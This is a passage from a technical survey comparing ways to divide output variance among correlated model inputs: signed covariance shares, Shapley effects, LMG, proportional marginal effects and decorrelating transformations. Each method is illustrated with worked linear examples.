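For curved models, the separation also avoids double counting. Chastaing and colleagues tested y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with positively correlated inputs. Conventional Sobol' indices, estimated from the data, added up to 1.7 instead of 1. The exact new indices were 0.39 for each input and 0.22 for their interaction. Each 0.39 consisted of 0.25 from the input's own variance and 0.14 from covariance.

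These numbers depend on the choice of component functions, because there is more than one reasonable way to split a curved model into components when its inputs are dependent. Chastaing and colleagues require each component to be uncorrelated with every component that uses only some of its inputs, and prove that this makes the decomposition unique under a condition on the joint distribution. OpenTURNS's *Sensivity analysis with correlated inputs* describes a shortcut that fits polynomials as if the inputs were independent, then evaluates them on correlated data. *ANOVA decomposition of conditional Gaussian processes for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2013) instead uses a statistical model of the function, and warns that one of its settings may strongly affect the indices. *Analytic sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input variables* (2017) stays closest to the gradient,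 using partial derivatives at the centre of the inputs together with the inputs' covariances.

The terms also vary between authors. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis in the presence of correlated input variables* (Most, 2024) also separates correlated and uncorrelated parts, but by dividing the other inputs into a part that follows xᵢ and a remainder.

Engineers use the indices to decide where to intervene. *Advances in Bayesian Probabilistic Modeling for Industrial Applications* (2020) mentions several industrial applications. For a power system with fluctuating inputs, *A Comparative Study of Polynomial Chaos Expansion-Based Methods for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) recommends completely smoothing out the inputs with the largest ANCOVA indices as the most effective choice.

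That recommendation can fail even in a linear model. Take y = 2a + b + 3c, where each input has variance 1, a is uncorrelated with the others, and b and c have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of y is 19.4, and the shares are 21% for a, 19% for b and 60% for c. Holding a constant lowers the variance to 15.4, but holding b constant lowers it to 13, because this removes the whole cross term between b and c, not just b's half. Euler's argument covers small reductions, for which a is the better choice.

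### ExCIR

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, use the covariance between input and output in a score for trained machine-learning models. They call it ExCIR, for Explainability through Correlation Impact Ratio. For each case, the method multiplies the input's deviation from its centre by the output's deviation from its centre, where the centre is the midpoint between the lower and upper quartiles. If N is the sum of these products and D is the sum of their absolute values, the score is

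½(1 + N/D)

A score of 1 means the input and the output are always on the same side of their centres, 0 means they are always on opposite sides, and ½ is neutral.

If the centres were means, N would be the covariance times the number of cases. But ExCIR uses no gradient, and its scores do not add up to 1 because D differs from input to input. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, with normally distributed inputs, the scores would be about 0.996 for x₁ and 0.956 for x₂, compared with variance shares of 71% and 29%. The score reflects how consistently an input moves with the output, but is a poor guide to how much of the output's variation the input accounts for.

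ExCIR gives a high score to an input that the model does not use if that input duplicates one the model does use, whereas the unused input's signed covariance share is zero. Reversing an input's scale, for example by recording nearness instead of distance, turns an ExCIR score of 0.9 into 0.1. The signed covariance share stays the same, because the sensitivity and the covariance both change sign. ExCIR can therefore rank last an input that strongly lowers the output.

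The main advantage of ExCIR is speed. In one comparison it took 0.17 seconds and SHAP took 24.89, and the two rankings had an agreement of 0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1. ExCIR was worse than permutation importance at selecting inputs. Classification accuracy with only the eight top-ranked inputs averaged 62% for ExCIR and 77% for permutation importance. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that the score fails on some nonlinear relationships and that confounding distorts it. For correlated inputs they recommend BlockCIR, a version that scores a whole group together.

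### Negative shares

Most critics of the signed covariance share object to its negative values. A variance cannot be negative, and no input can explain less than 0% of it, so 133% and −33% cannot be portions of the variance.

A result from Cooke and colleagues shows what a negative share means. For jointly normal variables and some others, correlated or not, the average value of xᵢ among cases with a given output is a linear function of that output, with slope Cov(xᵢ, y)/Var(y). Multiplying this slope by gᵢ gives the signed covariance share, which is therefore the average change in the input's contribution when the output is one unit higher. The contributions add up to the output, so these changes add up to 1, but an individual contribution can fall, which makes its share negative.

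Suppose a model of house prices is 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is floor area and x₂ is the number of rooms, both rescaled to variance 1. At a given floor area, more rooms mean smaller rooms and a lower price. If the correlation is 0.8, the shares are again 133% and −33%. Among houses priced $30,000 above the average, floor area contributes $40,000 more than average. The number of rooms contributes $10,000 less than average, because expensive houses tend to have more rooms.

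The usual reply to the critics is that a negative share marks an input whose variation offsets that of the others. This is correct but incomplete, because the offsetting is mutual. In the running example at ρ = −0.8, the cross term is −3.2 and each input is charged half of this, −1.6. Only x₂ has a negative share, because its own term is 1, while x₁'s is 4.

Pratt did not defend negative values in this way. According to Thomas and colleagues (2008), his axioms justify the measure only when every product is positive, and he took a negative one as a sign that the situation was "too complex for a single measure". Some negative values are also artefacts of unstable coefficients. Thomas and colleagues cite a case in which a large negative share became a small positive one under ridge regression, which stabilises coefficients when inputs are nearly collinear. A share that stays negative under such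 a check is meaningful as an average movement or a rate of change, but not as an amount of explained variance.

### Shares of zero

A share of zero is easier to misread, because it seems to mean that the input does not matter. In the running example at ρ = −0.5, the contributions can be drawn as arrows of lengths 2 and 1 at an angle of 120°. The shorter arrow, for x₂, is at right angles to their sum, so it has no component along the total and its share is zero.

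The model nevertheless relies on x₂. Replacing x₂ by its mean changes the output by a mean square of 1, a third of the output variance. Nor can x₁ alone predict the output exactly. With normally distributed inputs, it leaves a quarter of the output variance unexplained. Since x₂ is uncorrelated with y, it behaves like a suppressor variable, whose signed covariance share is always zero.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proposes a minimal requirement for importance measures, based on whether the target still depends on an input once the other inputs are known. By that criterion, x₂ is an important input.

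In the extreme case, the sum never varies and every allocation is zero. *Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions* (2025) includes such cases when it applies the variance game to three variables that are each 0 or 1. For example, if exactly one of the three equals 1 at a time, and each is equally likely to be that one, then each has a variance of 2/9 but zero covariance with the sum. Fixing any one of them at its mean would raise the variance of the sum from 0 to 2/9.

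The structural and correlative parts distinguish x₂ from an unused input. At ρ = −0.5, x₂ has a structural part of 33% and a correlative part of −33%, while both parts are zero for an unused input. An analyst who dropped every input with a total of zero would discard x₂ along with the unused inputs. Li, Rabitz and colleagues therefore advise analysts to consider the total, structural and correlative indices together when judging an input's importance.

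## The view that shared variance should be averaged over all orders of the inputs

The signed covariance share can be negative because it divides cross terms, which can be negative. The Shapley effect avoids this by measuring how much each input improves a prediction of the output. For example, knowing a house's floor area helps a person predict the model's price. Learning the number of rooms as well can only improve the best prediction, on average over many houses. The size of the improvement depends on what the person already knew, so the Shapley effect averages it over every order in which the inputs could become known.

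### Explained variance

The best prediction of y from x₁ alone is the conditional expectation E[y | x₁], the average output among all cases with the same value of x₁. It has the smallest mean squared error of any prediction that uses only x₁. Its variance across cases is the variance that x₁ explains. The variance that x₁ leaves unexplained is the variance of y among cases with the same x₁, averaged over the values of x₁. By the law of total variance, the two parts add up exactly:

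Var(y) = Var(E[y | x₁]) + E[Var(y | x₁)]

The same equation holds for any group u of inputs. The group's explained variance, v(u), is 0 when the group is empty and Var(y) when it contains every input.

In the running example, y = 2x₁ + x₂, suppose the inputs are normally distributed. The best prediction of x₂ from x₁ is ρx₁, so the best prediction of y from x₁ is (2 + ρ)x₁, which explains a variance of (2 + ρ)². At ρ = 0.5, that is 6.25 of the total variance of 7. Likewise, x₂ alone explains (1 + 2ρ)², which is 4. The two figures add up to more than 7 because each input also predicts part of the other's contribution.

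### Averaging over the orders

We can avoid counting the shared variance twice by revealing the inputs one at a time and crediting each with the additional variance it explains. Two inputs can be revealed in two orders.

| Correlation ρ | Order | Added by x₁ | Added by x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x₁, then x₂ | 6.25 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 0.5 | x₂, then x₁ | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | Average | 4.625 (66%) | 2.375 (34%) | 7 |
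| −0.5 | x₁, then x₂ | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| −0.5 | x₂, then x₁ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −0.5 | Average | 2.625 (87.5%) | 0.375 (12.5%) | 3 |

At ρ = −0.5, x₂ has a signed covariance share of zero. It adds nothing to the explained variance when it comes first and a quarter of the output variance when it comes second, so its Shapley effect is the average of the two, 12.5%.

With n inputs there are n! orders. Many of them place the same group u before input i, so the average reduces to a sum over groups:

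Shᵢ = (1/n) Σ_u [v(u with i) − v(u)] / [C(n − 1, |u|) Var(y)]

Here u runs over every group that does not contain i, |u| is the number of inputs in u, and C(n − 1, |u|) is the number of such groups of that size.

No step in any order can be negative, because a prediction that can use one more input is at least as good as one that cannot, so the averages cannot be negative either. The steps in each order add up to Var(y), so the averages, as fractions of Var(y), add up to 1. Both results hold for any dependence between the inputs, provided the output has a finite variance.

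This average is the Shapley value from game theory, with a group's worth defined as the variance it explains. The same rule produces the signed covariance share when a group's worth is the variance of the sum of its contributions. Shapley proved that the rule is the only one with all four of these properties: the amounts add up to the total, inputs that add equally to every group get equal amounts, an input that adds nothing to any group gets zero, and when two games are added together, each input's amount is the sum of its amounts in the two games. Owen proposed explained variance as the worth of a group in 2014, for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum, in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, analysed the measure further and named it the Shapley effect.

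For two inputs in a linear model, Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, gives a formula that shows how the Shapley effect differs from the signed covariance share. Before division by Var(y), the amount for x₁ is

g₁²σ₁² + g₁g₂Cov(x₁, x₂) + ½ρ²(g₂²σ₂² − g₁²σ₁²)

The first two terms are the numerator of the signed covariance share. The last term moves variance from the input with the larger own term to the input with the smaller one, in proportion to the square of the correlation. In the running example, the variance assigned to x₁ is 4 + 2ρ − 1.5ρ², and the variance assigned to x₂ is 1 + 2ρ + 1.5ρ². The share of x₁ is 80% at ρ = 0, peaks at 87.5% when ρ = −0.5, returns to 80% at ρ = −0.8, and approaches 50% as ρ approaches +1 or −1.

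### The formula for linear models with Gaussian inputs

Conditional expectations are usually hard to compute, but a linear model with jointly normal (Gaussian) inputs needs only its gradient g and the covariance matrix Σ. Let u be the inputs already known and r the rest. The variance still unexplained is

Var(y | x_u) = g_rᵀ(Σ_rr − Σ_ru Σ_uu⁻¹ Σ_ur)g_r

where the subscripts pick out the matching rows and columns of Σ. The matrix in brackets is the covariance matrix of the remaining inputs, minus the part of their variation that the known inputs predict. With normal inputs it is the same whatever values the known inputs take. Each step of an order is the drop in this unexplained variance when one more input joins u.

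In the running example, knowing x₁ reduces the variance of x₂ from 1 to 1 − ρ². At ρ = 0.5, this leaves 1² × 0.75 = 0.75 of the variance of y unexplained. Knowing x₂ instead leaves 2² × 0.75 = 3. Subtracting these from the total variance of 7 gives the 6.25 and 4 in the table.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, simplify the drop to

Cov(xᵢ, y | x_u)² / Var(xᵢ | x_u)

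which is a square divided by a variance and so is visibly non-negative. Averaging it over the groups u gives the Shapley effect.

For a curved model, using the gradient at the mean in the same formula gives the Shapley effects of the model's linear approximation. Broto, Bachoc and colleagues prove in *Gaussian linear approximation for the estimation of the Shapley effects* (2021) that these effects approach those of the curved model as the input variances shrink.

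### The LMG measure in regression

Statisticians used the same rule decades before Owen's proposal. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold described it in a 1980 textbook, and it is now called LMG after their initials. An analyst adds the inputs to a linear regression one at a time, records how much R² rises at each step, and averages each input's increases over all orders. LMG uses the best linear prediction at every step, so it does not require normal inputs. When the inputs are normal and the regression has no error term, LMG equals the Shapley effect in a large sample.

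Kruskal made the idea better known in 1987. He recommended using a relevant order of the inputs if one is known, and averaging over all orders otherwise. His main version divided each step by the variance still unexplained at that point, so its results do not add up to R². According to Grömping, researchers in other fields reinvented LMG several times, under names such as "hierarchical partitioning" and as part of "dominance analysis". Stufken pointed out in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning is the Shapley value.

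Grömping lists four properties that statisticians have asked of such measures. The shares should add up to the explained variance, no share should be negative, an input with a zero coefficient should get a zero share, and an input with a non-zero coefficient should get a non-zero share. She considers the first two indispensable and rejects Pratt's measure because it can give negative shares. LMG has every property except a zero share for a zero coefficient.

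### Dependent inputs

Owen and Prieur argue that Shapley effects solve two problems with decompositions like the one by Chastaing and colleagues. Those decompositions can give inputs negative importance, and they require a condition on the joint distribution that even correlated normal inputs don't meet. The condition also fails when some combinations of inputs are impossible, whereas the Shapley effect averages only over combinations that occur.

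Owen and Prieur give the example of predicting a sea turtle's weight from whether it is carrying eggs and whether it is male. No turtle is both, but the Shapley effects can still be computed because they don't require the weight of a male with eggs. Suppose half of the turtles are male, 20% are females with eggs and 30% are other females. Suppose eggs add 10 kg and males weigh 10 kg less than females without eggs. The variance of weight is then 61 kg². Knowing only about eggs explains 42.25 kg² of it, and knowing only the sex explains 49 kg². Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley effects of 44% for eggs and 56% for sex.

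Owen and Prieur also prove that replacing an input with an invertible function of itself, such as its logarithm, doesn't change any of the effects if the model's predictions stay the same. Two inputs that determine each other therefore get equal shares.

In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017), Iooss and Prieur compare Shapley effects with two Sobol' indices. An input's first-order index is the fraction of variance it explains alone, and its total index is the fraction left unexplained when all the other inputs are known. With two inputs, an input's Shapley effect is the midpoint of its two indices. For x₁ at ρ = 0.5, the first-order index is 89%, the total index is 43%, and the Shapley effect is 66%.

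Owen proved that for independent inputs the Shapley effect lies between the two indices, which are easier to compute and so provide useful bounds. Iooss and Prieur show that the Shapley effect can fall outside these bounds when inputs are correlated. In the model y = x₁ + x₂x₃, where each input has variance 1 and only x₁ and x₃ are correlated, the Shapley effect of x₃ exceeds both of its indices when the absolute value of the correlation is between about 0.655 and 0.775.

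### Shapley effects and SHAP values

SHAP also uses the Shapley value, but it explains one prediction. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as dividing the difference between that prediction and a reference, typically the average prediction, among the inputs. SHAP values are in the output's units and can be negative, because an input can lower a prediction.

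In the running example at ρ = 0.5, with both means equal to zero, the prediction for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 is 1, and the average prediction is 0. Given only x₁, the expected output is 2.5, and given only x₂ it is −2. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of 2.75 and −1.75. A common version of SHAP ignores the correlation when it fills in the missing input and gives 2 and −1, but neither version's values are shares of variance.

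Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) show how the two kinds of explanation are connected in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*. For one case, a group's worth is the squared difference between the expected output given that group's values and the average output. Averaging the resulting Shapley values over all cases gives the Shapley effects before division by Var(y). Averaging the squares of ordinary SHAP values gives a different result. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, the version of SHAP that uses the correlation gives 4.19 for x₁ instead of 4.625.

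### A share for an input the model ignores

The main objection to Shapley effects is that they can give a large share to an input the model does not use. Suppose y = x₁, and x₂ is an unused input with correlation ρ to x₁. Both are normal with variance 1. If x₁ becomes known first, it explains everything and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ comes first, the best prediction of y is ρx₂, which explains ρ² of the variance. The average for x₂ is

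(0 + ρ²) / 2 = ρ²/2

At ρ = 0.9, x₂'s share is 40.5% and x₁'s is 59.5%. The own-term score and the signed covariance share of x₂ are both zero because the output's sensitivity to x₂ is zero.

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) calls this result "Shapley's joke". The result makes the Shapley effect unreliable for finding out which inputs a model uses. An analyst who cannot see inside the model cannot tell from a share of 40.5% whether x₂ appears in it. Strong correlation also makes it harder to rank the inputs that the model does use. In y = x₁ + βx₂ + x₃, where x₁ is independent of the other two inputs, the shares of x₂ and x₃ become equal as the correlation between these two inputs approaches 1, however large β is.

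Grömping defends the non-zero share on causal grounds. Suppose a household's energy bill depends only on how much heating it uses. Outdoor temperature then has a coefficient of zero in a regression that includes heating use, but cold weather is a reason the heating is on, so a share of zero would be misleading. The dryness of the indoor air also has a coefficient of zero, but it is a consequence of heating, so a share of zero seems right. The regression looks the same in both cases, and Grömping regards LMG's equalising term as a precaution against this uncertainty.

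Each order matches one causal direction. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂ should come first, and its share at ρ = 0.9 is 81%. If x₁ causes x₂, x₁ should come first, and the share of x₂ is zero. The Shapley effect of 40.5% is halfway between these shares and is correct in neither case. It is a reasonable summary for someone who does not know the causal structure, but a poor substitute for finding out what it is. Shapley described his value as an assessment based on "ignorance or disregard" of how the players are organised.

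For some purposes an unused input should have a positive share. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (Ruess, 2024) proposes these measures for checking whether automated decisions depend on sensitive characteristics such as gender. A lending model that never receives an applicant's gender can still produce decisions that vary with it, through correlated inputs. The Shapley effect would detect this dependence, whereas a score based on sensitivities would be zero for gender. A positive Shapley effect would not, however, show whether the model uses gender directly.

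A Shapley effect of zero, however, is easy to interpret. Every step averaged into it must be zero, so the input explains no variance alone and adds none to any group of inputs. Iooss and Prieur therefore recommend Shapley effects for identifying inputs that an analyst can safely fix. They do not recommend these effects for choosing which inputs to fix to reach a target output variance, because each effect includes variance from other inputs.

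### Proportional marginal effects

As a remedy, Herin and colleagues still average over all orders but weight them unequally. Their proportional marginal effects extend Feldman's regression measure, the proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), to nonlinear models. An order gets more weight when its early inputs leave little variance unexplained. Its weight is proportional to 1 divided by the product of the unexplained variances after each input is added, excluding the last.

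In the running example at ρ = 0.5, the unexplained variance is 0.75 after x₁ and 3 after x₂. The weights are therefore in the ratio 1/0.75 to 1/3, which gives 80% to the order that starts with x₁ and 20% to the other. The amount for x₁ is 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6, or 80% of the variance. If y = x₁, nothing remains unexplained after x₁, so the order that starts with x₁ gets all the weight and x₂ gets zero. Herin and colleagues prove that unused inputs get zero and used inputs get a positive share, provided no input is an exact function of the others.

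| Correlation ρ | Signed covariance share | Shapley effect | Proportional marginal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 67% and 33% | 53% and 47% | 80% and 20% |
| 0.5 | 71% and 29% | 66% and 34% | 80% and 20% |
| −0.5 | 100% and 0% | 87.5% and 12.5% | 80% and 20% |
| −0.8 | 133% and −33% | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% |

For two inputs in a linear model, the proportional marginal effects equal each own term divided by the sum of own terms, but this does not hold for more inputs. If we add to the running example a third input z with variance 1, sensitivity 1 and no correlation with the others, dividing by the sum of own terms gives x₂ and z 17% each at ρ = 0.5. The proportional marginal effects are 17.5% for x₂ and 12.5% for z, because the cross term is split only between x₁ and x₂, in proportion to their own terms.

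Herin and colleagues also compared the measures on a model of a robot arm with four segments, whose lengths and angles were strongly correlated. The first segment's length ranked highest on both measures, with a Shapley effect of 35% and a proportional marginal effect of 48%. For the second segment's length, the figures were 18% and 12%. Compared with the Shapley effects, the proportional effects generally gave larger shares to the most influential inputs and smaller shares to the inputs correlated with them. Herin and colleagues describe their testing as limited and recommend computing both measures. An input with a clear Shapley effect but a proportional marginal effect of zero matters only through its correlation with other inputs.

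The proportional weights add sampling error to the shares, because the analyst has to estimate the weights from the same data as the explained variances. In Grömping's simulations with four inputs, PMVD shares varied clearly more between samples than LMG shares when the inputs were positively correlated. As all the inputs approach perfect correlation, LMG shares approach equality, while PMVD shares approach limits that depend on the coefficients, which are then very hard to estimate from the data.

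### The number of subsets

Exact computation requires the explained variance of every group of inputs, and n inputs form 2ⁿ groups. There are about a thousand groups for 10 inputs, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. Going through the orders separately would take far longer, since 10 inputs have 3.6 million orders. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis*, by Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo, presents algorithms that reduce the amount of computation from n! × n to 2ⁿ, including for dependent inputs. The Gaussian linear formula makes the explained variance of each group quick to compute but does not reduce the number of groups. Broto and colleagues report that the computation is almost instantaneous below 15 inputs and becomes difficult from about 25.

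Without the formula, an analyst has to estimate each conditional variance by sampling. On a curved test function with four inputs, Broto and colleagues needed about 5 seconds for one sampling estimate and about 0.002 seconds for the linear approximation. Sampling some of the orders at random avoids evaluating an exponential number of groups, but adds random error. For slow simulators, Iooss and Prieur replace the model with a fast statistical approximation. On a standard test function, an approximation built from 200 model runs gave satisfactory estimates of the Shapley effects, but accuracy fell quickly as the approximation got worse.

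Independent blocks of inputs reduce the work much further. If the model is linear and inputs are correlated only within their own block, knowing an input in one block doesn't help predict the contributions of the others. The variance an input adds then depends only on which members of its own block are already known, so the analyst can divide each block's variance separately. Thirty inputs in six blocks of five require 6 × 32 = 192 groups instead of about a billion.

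The earlier model y = 2a + b + 3c, in which only b and c are correlated, has two such blocks: a alone, and b with c. The Shapley effect of a is 21%, the same as its signed covariance share. The two-input formula divides the rest into 36% for b and 44% for c, whereas their signed covariance shares are 19% and 60%. Splitting the inputs into blocks saves computation only when the covariance matrix has zeros in the right places, so a single block of 30 correlated inputs would still require all of the roughly one billion groups.

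## The view that correlated inputs should first be rewritten as independent ones

When inputs are uncorrelated, their own terms add up to the whole linearised variance. An analyst with correlated inputs can therefore look for uncorrelated inputs that describe the same variation, and use the own terms of those inputs instead. Choosing the new inputs is difficult because many sets reproduce the same covariance matrix.

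### Adding the common cause as an input

Clauses 5.2.4 and 5.2.5 of the metrology guide recommend this approach when two inputs depend on the same instrument or influence. In JCGM's example, a laboratory uses one thermometer to work out temperature corrections for two quantities. An error in the thermometer shifts both corrections, so the corrected quantities are correlated. The laboratory can instead use the uncorrected quantities as inputs and add the thermometer's calibration as a separate input. The errors in the new inputs are independent, so there are no cross terms.

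The running example, y = 2x₁ + x₂, shows what happens to the shares. Suppose x₁ = u₁ + c and x₂ = u₂ + c, where u₁ and u₂ are the uncorrected quantities and c is the thermometer's correction. If all three are independent with variance 0.5, then x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, as before. Substitution gives

y = 2(u₁ + c) + (u₂ + c) = 2u₁ + u₂ + 3c

The own terms are 2 for u₁, 0.5 for u₂ and 4.5 for c, which add up to the full variance of 7. The thermometer (c) accounts for 64% of this, so a better thermometer would help more than better readings of both quantities. For the ten resistors, the shared standard would account for all of the variance.

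The shares also stay non-negative when the inputs are negatively correlated. If the thermometer's error raises x₁ and lowers x₂, their correlation is −0.5 and the model becomes y = 2u₁ + u₂ + c. The own terms are then 2, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 3.

JCGM gives the same advice for ambient temperature, air pressure and humidity. In many cases their effects on different inputs are nearly unrelated, so the laboratory can treat the inputs as uncorrelated. If it can't, it can add the shared influence as another input.

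Rewriting correlated inputs as independent ones works if the analyst knows their common cause and how strongly it affects each input. Laboratory researchers often know this because they chose the instruments, but someone with a table of house data usually doesn't. Larger houses have more rooms, but the table may have no column for whatever determines both size and number of rooms.

The correlation alone is not enough to reconstruct the cause. Suppose each unit of an unobserved cause with variance 1 raises x₁ by a and x₂ by b, and the rest of each input is independent. A correlation of 0.5 requires only that ab = 0.5. The cause contributes (2a + b)² to the variance of y, which is 4.5 if a and b are equal, 6.25 if a = 1 and b = 0.5, and 4 if a = 0.5 and b = 1. Its share of the variance can therefore be anything from 57% to 89%. If everything is normally distributed, no amount of data on x₁,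 x₂ and y can narrow this range.

### The Cholesky factor and the Rosenblatt transformation

When a = 1, the common cause is x₁ itself. Statisticians use this special case as a substitute when they don't know the real cause. They put the inputs in some order, keep the first unchanged, and replace each later input with the part that the earlier ones don't predict.

For normally distributed inputs, the Cholesky factor of the covariance matrix does this in one step. It is the matrix L that has zeros above the diagonal and satisfies LLᵀ = Σ. The inputs are then x = μ + Lz, where the entries of z are independent and have variance 1. In the running example, with means of zero,

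x₁ = z₁

x₂ = ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²) z₂

The variance of x₂ is ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1 and its covariance with x₁ is ρ, as required. A linear model's sensitivities to the new coordinates are the entries of Lᵀg, so the own terms are the squares of those entries.

Removing correlation is not enough for other distributions, because uncorrelated inputs can still depend on each other.

The Rosenblatt transformation removes all dependence between continuous inputs. It replaces the first input with its percentile, and each later input with its percentile among cases with the same values of the earlier inputs. A house might be at the 90th percentile for floor area and, among houses of that size, at the 20th percentile for energy use. The two percentiles are independent because at every floor area the second is spread evenly from 0 to 100. For normal inputs, the Rosenblatt and Cholesky coordinates contain the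 same information on different scales.

After either transformation, analysts can use the standard methods for independent inputs. Kardoš, Edeling and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of high-dimensional models with correlated inputs*, built both transformations into a software package. They give energy models as an example where correlations matter. Prices of liquid fuels and natural gas tend to rise together, so an analysis that ignores this correlation may underestimate the risk of high generating costs or power shortages.

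### The order of the inputs

The shares depend on which input comes first. At ρ = 0.5, starting with x₁ turns the running example into y = 2.5z₁ + 0.87z₂. Starting with x₂ instead gives x₂ = z₁ and x₁ = 0.5z₁ + 0.87z₂, so y = 2z₁ + 1.73z₂.

The Shapley effect averages the own terms. When x₁ comes first, x₁ gets 89% of the variance and x₂ gets 11%, but when x₂ comes first, x₁ gets 43% and x₂ gets 57%.

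Both orders describe the same model and data but rank the inputs differently. The covariance matrix fits both equally well, so the analyst must choose the order using other information, such as knowledge of which input influences the other.

An analyst without that knowledge can average the shares over all the orders, which gives the Shapley effects, or report the shares for more than one order. Kardoš and colleagues follow Mara and Tarantola, who give each input two indices, one that includes its correlated contributions and one that leaves them out. In the running example, these are the input's shares when it comes first and when it comes last. The two indices show how much of an input's share depends on the correlation, but they do not divide the variance among the inputs.

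In a curved model, the order can even determine whether the inputs seem to interact. An example is y = x₁ + x₂², again with normal inputs of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The model adds a function of x₁ to a function of x₂, so it contains no interaction. But if x₁ comes first, x₂² becomes (0.5z₁ + 0.87z₂)², which contains the product z₁z₂, and that product accounts for 25% of the output variance. If x₂ comes first, there is no product. An analysis that uses only the transformed coordinates mixes interactions in the model with those that come from the inputs' distribution. Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, stress that analysts need to separate the two.

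### The dependent derivative

Lamboni and Kucherenko (2021), in *Multivariate sensitivity analysis and derivative-based global sensitivity measures with dependent variables*, put each input first in turn and build the correlation into the derivative. For input i, they write every other input as a function of xᵢ and some independent noise. They then substitute these functions into the model and differentiate with respect to xᵢ, holding the noise fixed. By the chain rule, the result is

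dᵢ = gᵢ + Σⱼ gⱼ ∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ

where j runs over the other inputs. The sensitivity gᵢ is the direct effect of xᵢ on the output. The sum adds the effect of the changes in other inputs that accompany a change in xᵢ.

For normal inputs, the derivative in the formula is Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ)/σᵢ², the average change in xⱼ per unit increase in xᵢ. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, the dependent derivatives are 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 for x₁ and 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for x₂.

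In a linear model with normal inputs, the terms of the dependent derivative combine into dᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, y)/σᵢ². This is the slope of the best prediction of y from xᵢ alone, so the variance of that prediction, dᵢ²σᵢ², is the variance that the input explains when it comes first. The own term is gᵢ²σᵢ², and the numerator of the signed covariance share is gᵢdᵢσᵢ².

| Quantity at ρ = 0.5 | Formula | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
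|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own term | gᵢ²σᵢ² | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Numerator of signed covariance share | gᵢdᵢσᵢ² | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Variance explained first | dᵢ²σᵢ² | 6.25 | 4 | 10.25 |

Only the signed covariance numerators add up to the variance of 7.

The dependent derivative can have the opposite sign to the ordinary one, as Kardoš and colleagues also found in their experiments. The earlier model of house prices is 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is floor area, x₂ is number of rooms, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The ordinary derivative for rooms is −1, but the dependent derivative is −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6, because houses with more rooms tend to be larger.

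Multiplying by the input's variance matters as much here as it does for own terms. In *Comparison of Active Subspaces and Global Sensitivity Measures*, Kucherenko, Yatsyshin and Shah work through y = x₁ + x₂, where the dependent derivative for x₂ is 1 + ρσ₁/σ₂. As σ₂ approaches zero, this derivative becomes very large, because a tiny change in x₂ accompanies a large change in x₁, but the share of output variance that x₂ explains approaches only ρ².

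An input that the model ignores still gets a non-zero dependent derivative if it is correlated with one that the model uses. Lamboni and Kucherenko (2026), in *Active subspace methods and derivative-based Shapley effects for functions with non-independent variables*, consider this an advantage. They object that for y = x₁ the ordinary gradient gives x₂ no importance at any correlation, even at ±1, where each input determines the other.

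Besides the dependent derivatives, the same paper defines a corrected gradient meant to point in the direction in which the function varies most. For the running example at ρ = 0.5, the formula for normal inputs gives a corrected gradient of 2.67 and −1.33, while the dependent derivatives are 2.5 and 2, so the sign for x₂ differs. Lamboni and Kucherenko note that other descriptions of the dependence would produce other gradients.

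The 2021 paper provides upper bounds on total indices for screening out unimportant inputs, and these bounds need only the dependent derivatives. It also defines first-order indices that never exceed the corresponding total indices, whereas first-order Sobol' indices can exceed the total ones when inputs are correlated. *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects* (Lamboni, 2026) studies upper bounds that connect such indices to Shapley effects, since the simple bounds for independent inputs fail under dependence.

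### Disentangled Feature Importance

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, avoid choosing an order. Their method, DFI, transforms the data into independent coordinates, scores those coordinates, and maps the scores back to the original inputs.

Out of all the ways to reach independent standard normal coordinates, DFI uses the one that moves the data points the least, measured by average squared distance. Finding it is an optimal transport problem. For normal inputs, the solution is x = μ + Σ^½z, where Σ^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, this gives

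x₁ = 0.966z₁ + 0.259z₂

x₂ = 0.259z₁ + 0.966z₂

Neither input comes first. Substitution gives y = 2.191z₁ + 1.484z₂.

The score of a coordinate is the output variance that remains when all the other coordinates are known. Here the scores are 2.191² = 4.80 for z₁ and 1.484² = 2.20 for z₂. To carry them back, DFI multiplies each score by the squared sensitivity of the input to that coordinate, and adds the results. The squared sensitivities of x₁ are 0.933 and 0.067, so its amount is

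0.933 × 4.80 + 0.067 × 2.20 ≈ 4.625

The amount for x₂ is 2.375, so the shares are 66% and 34%, equal to the Shapley effects. DFI and the Shapley effects always agree in a linear model with two normal inputs of equal variance, but they can differ with more inputs. For example, if y = x₁ and three inputs have variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5, each unused input gets 10.2% from DFI and 9.7% from the Shapley effect.

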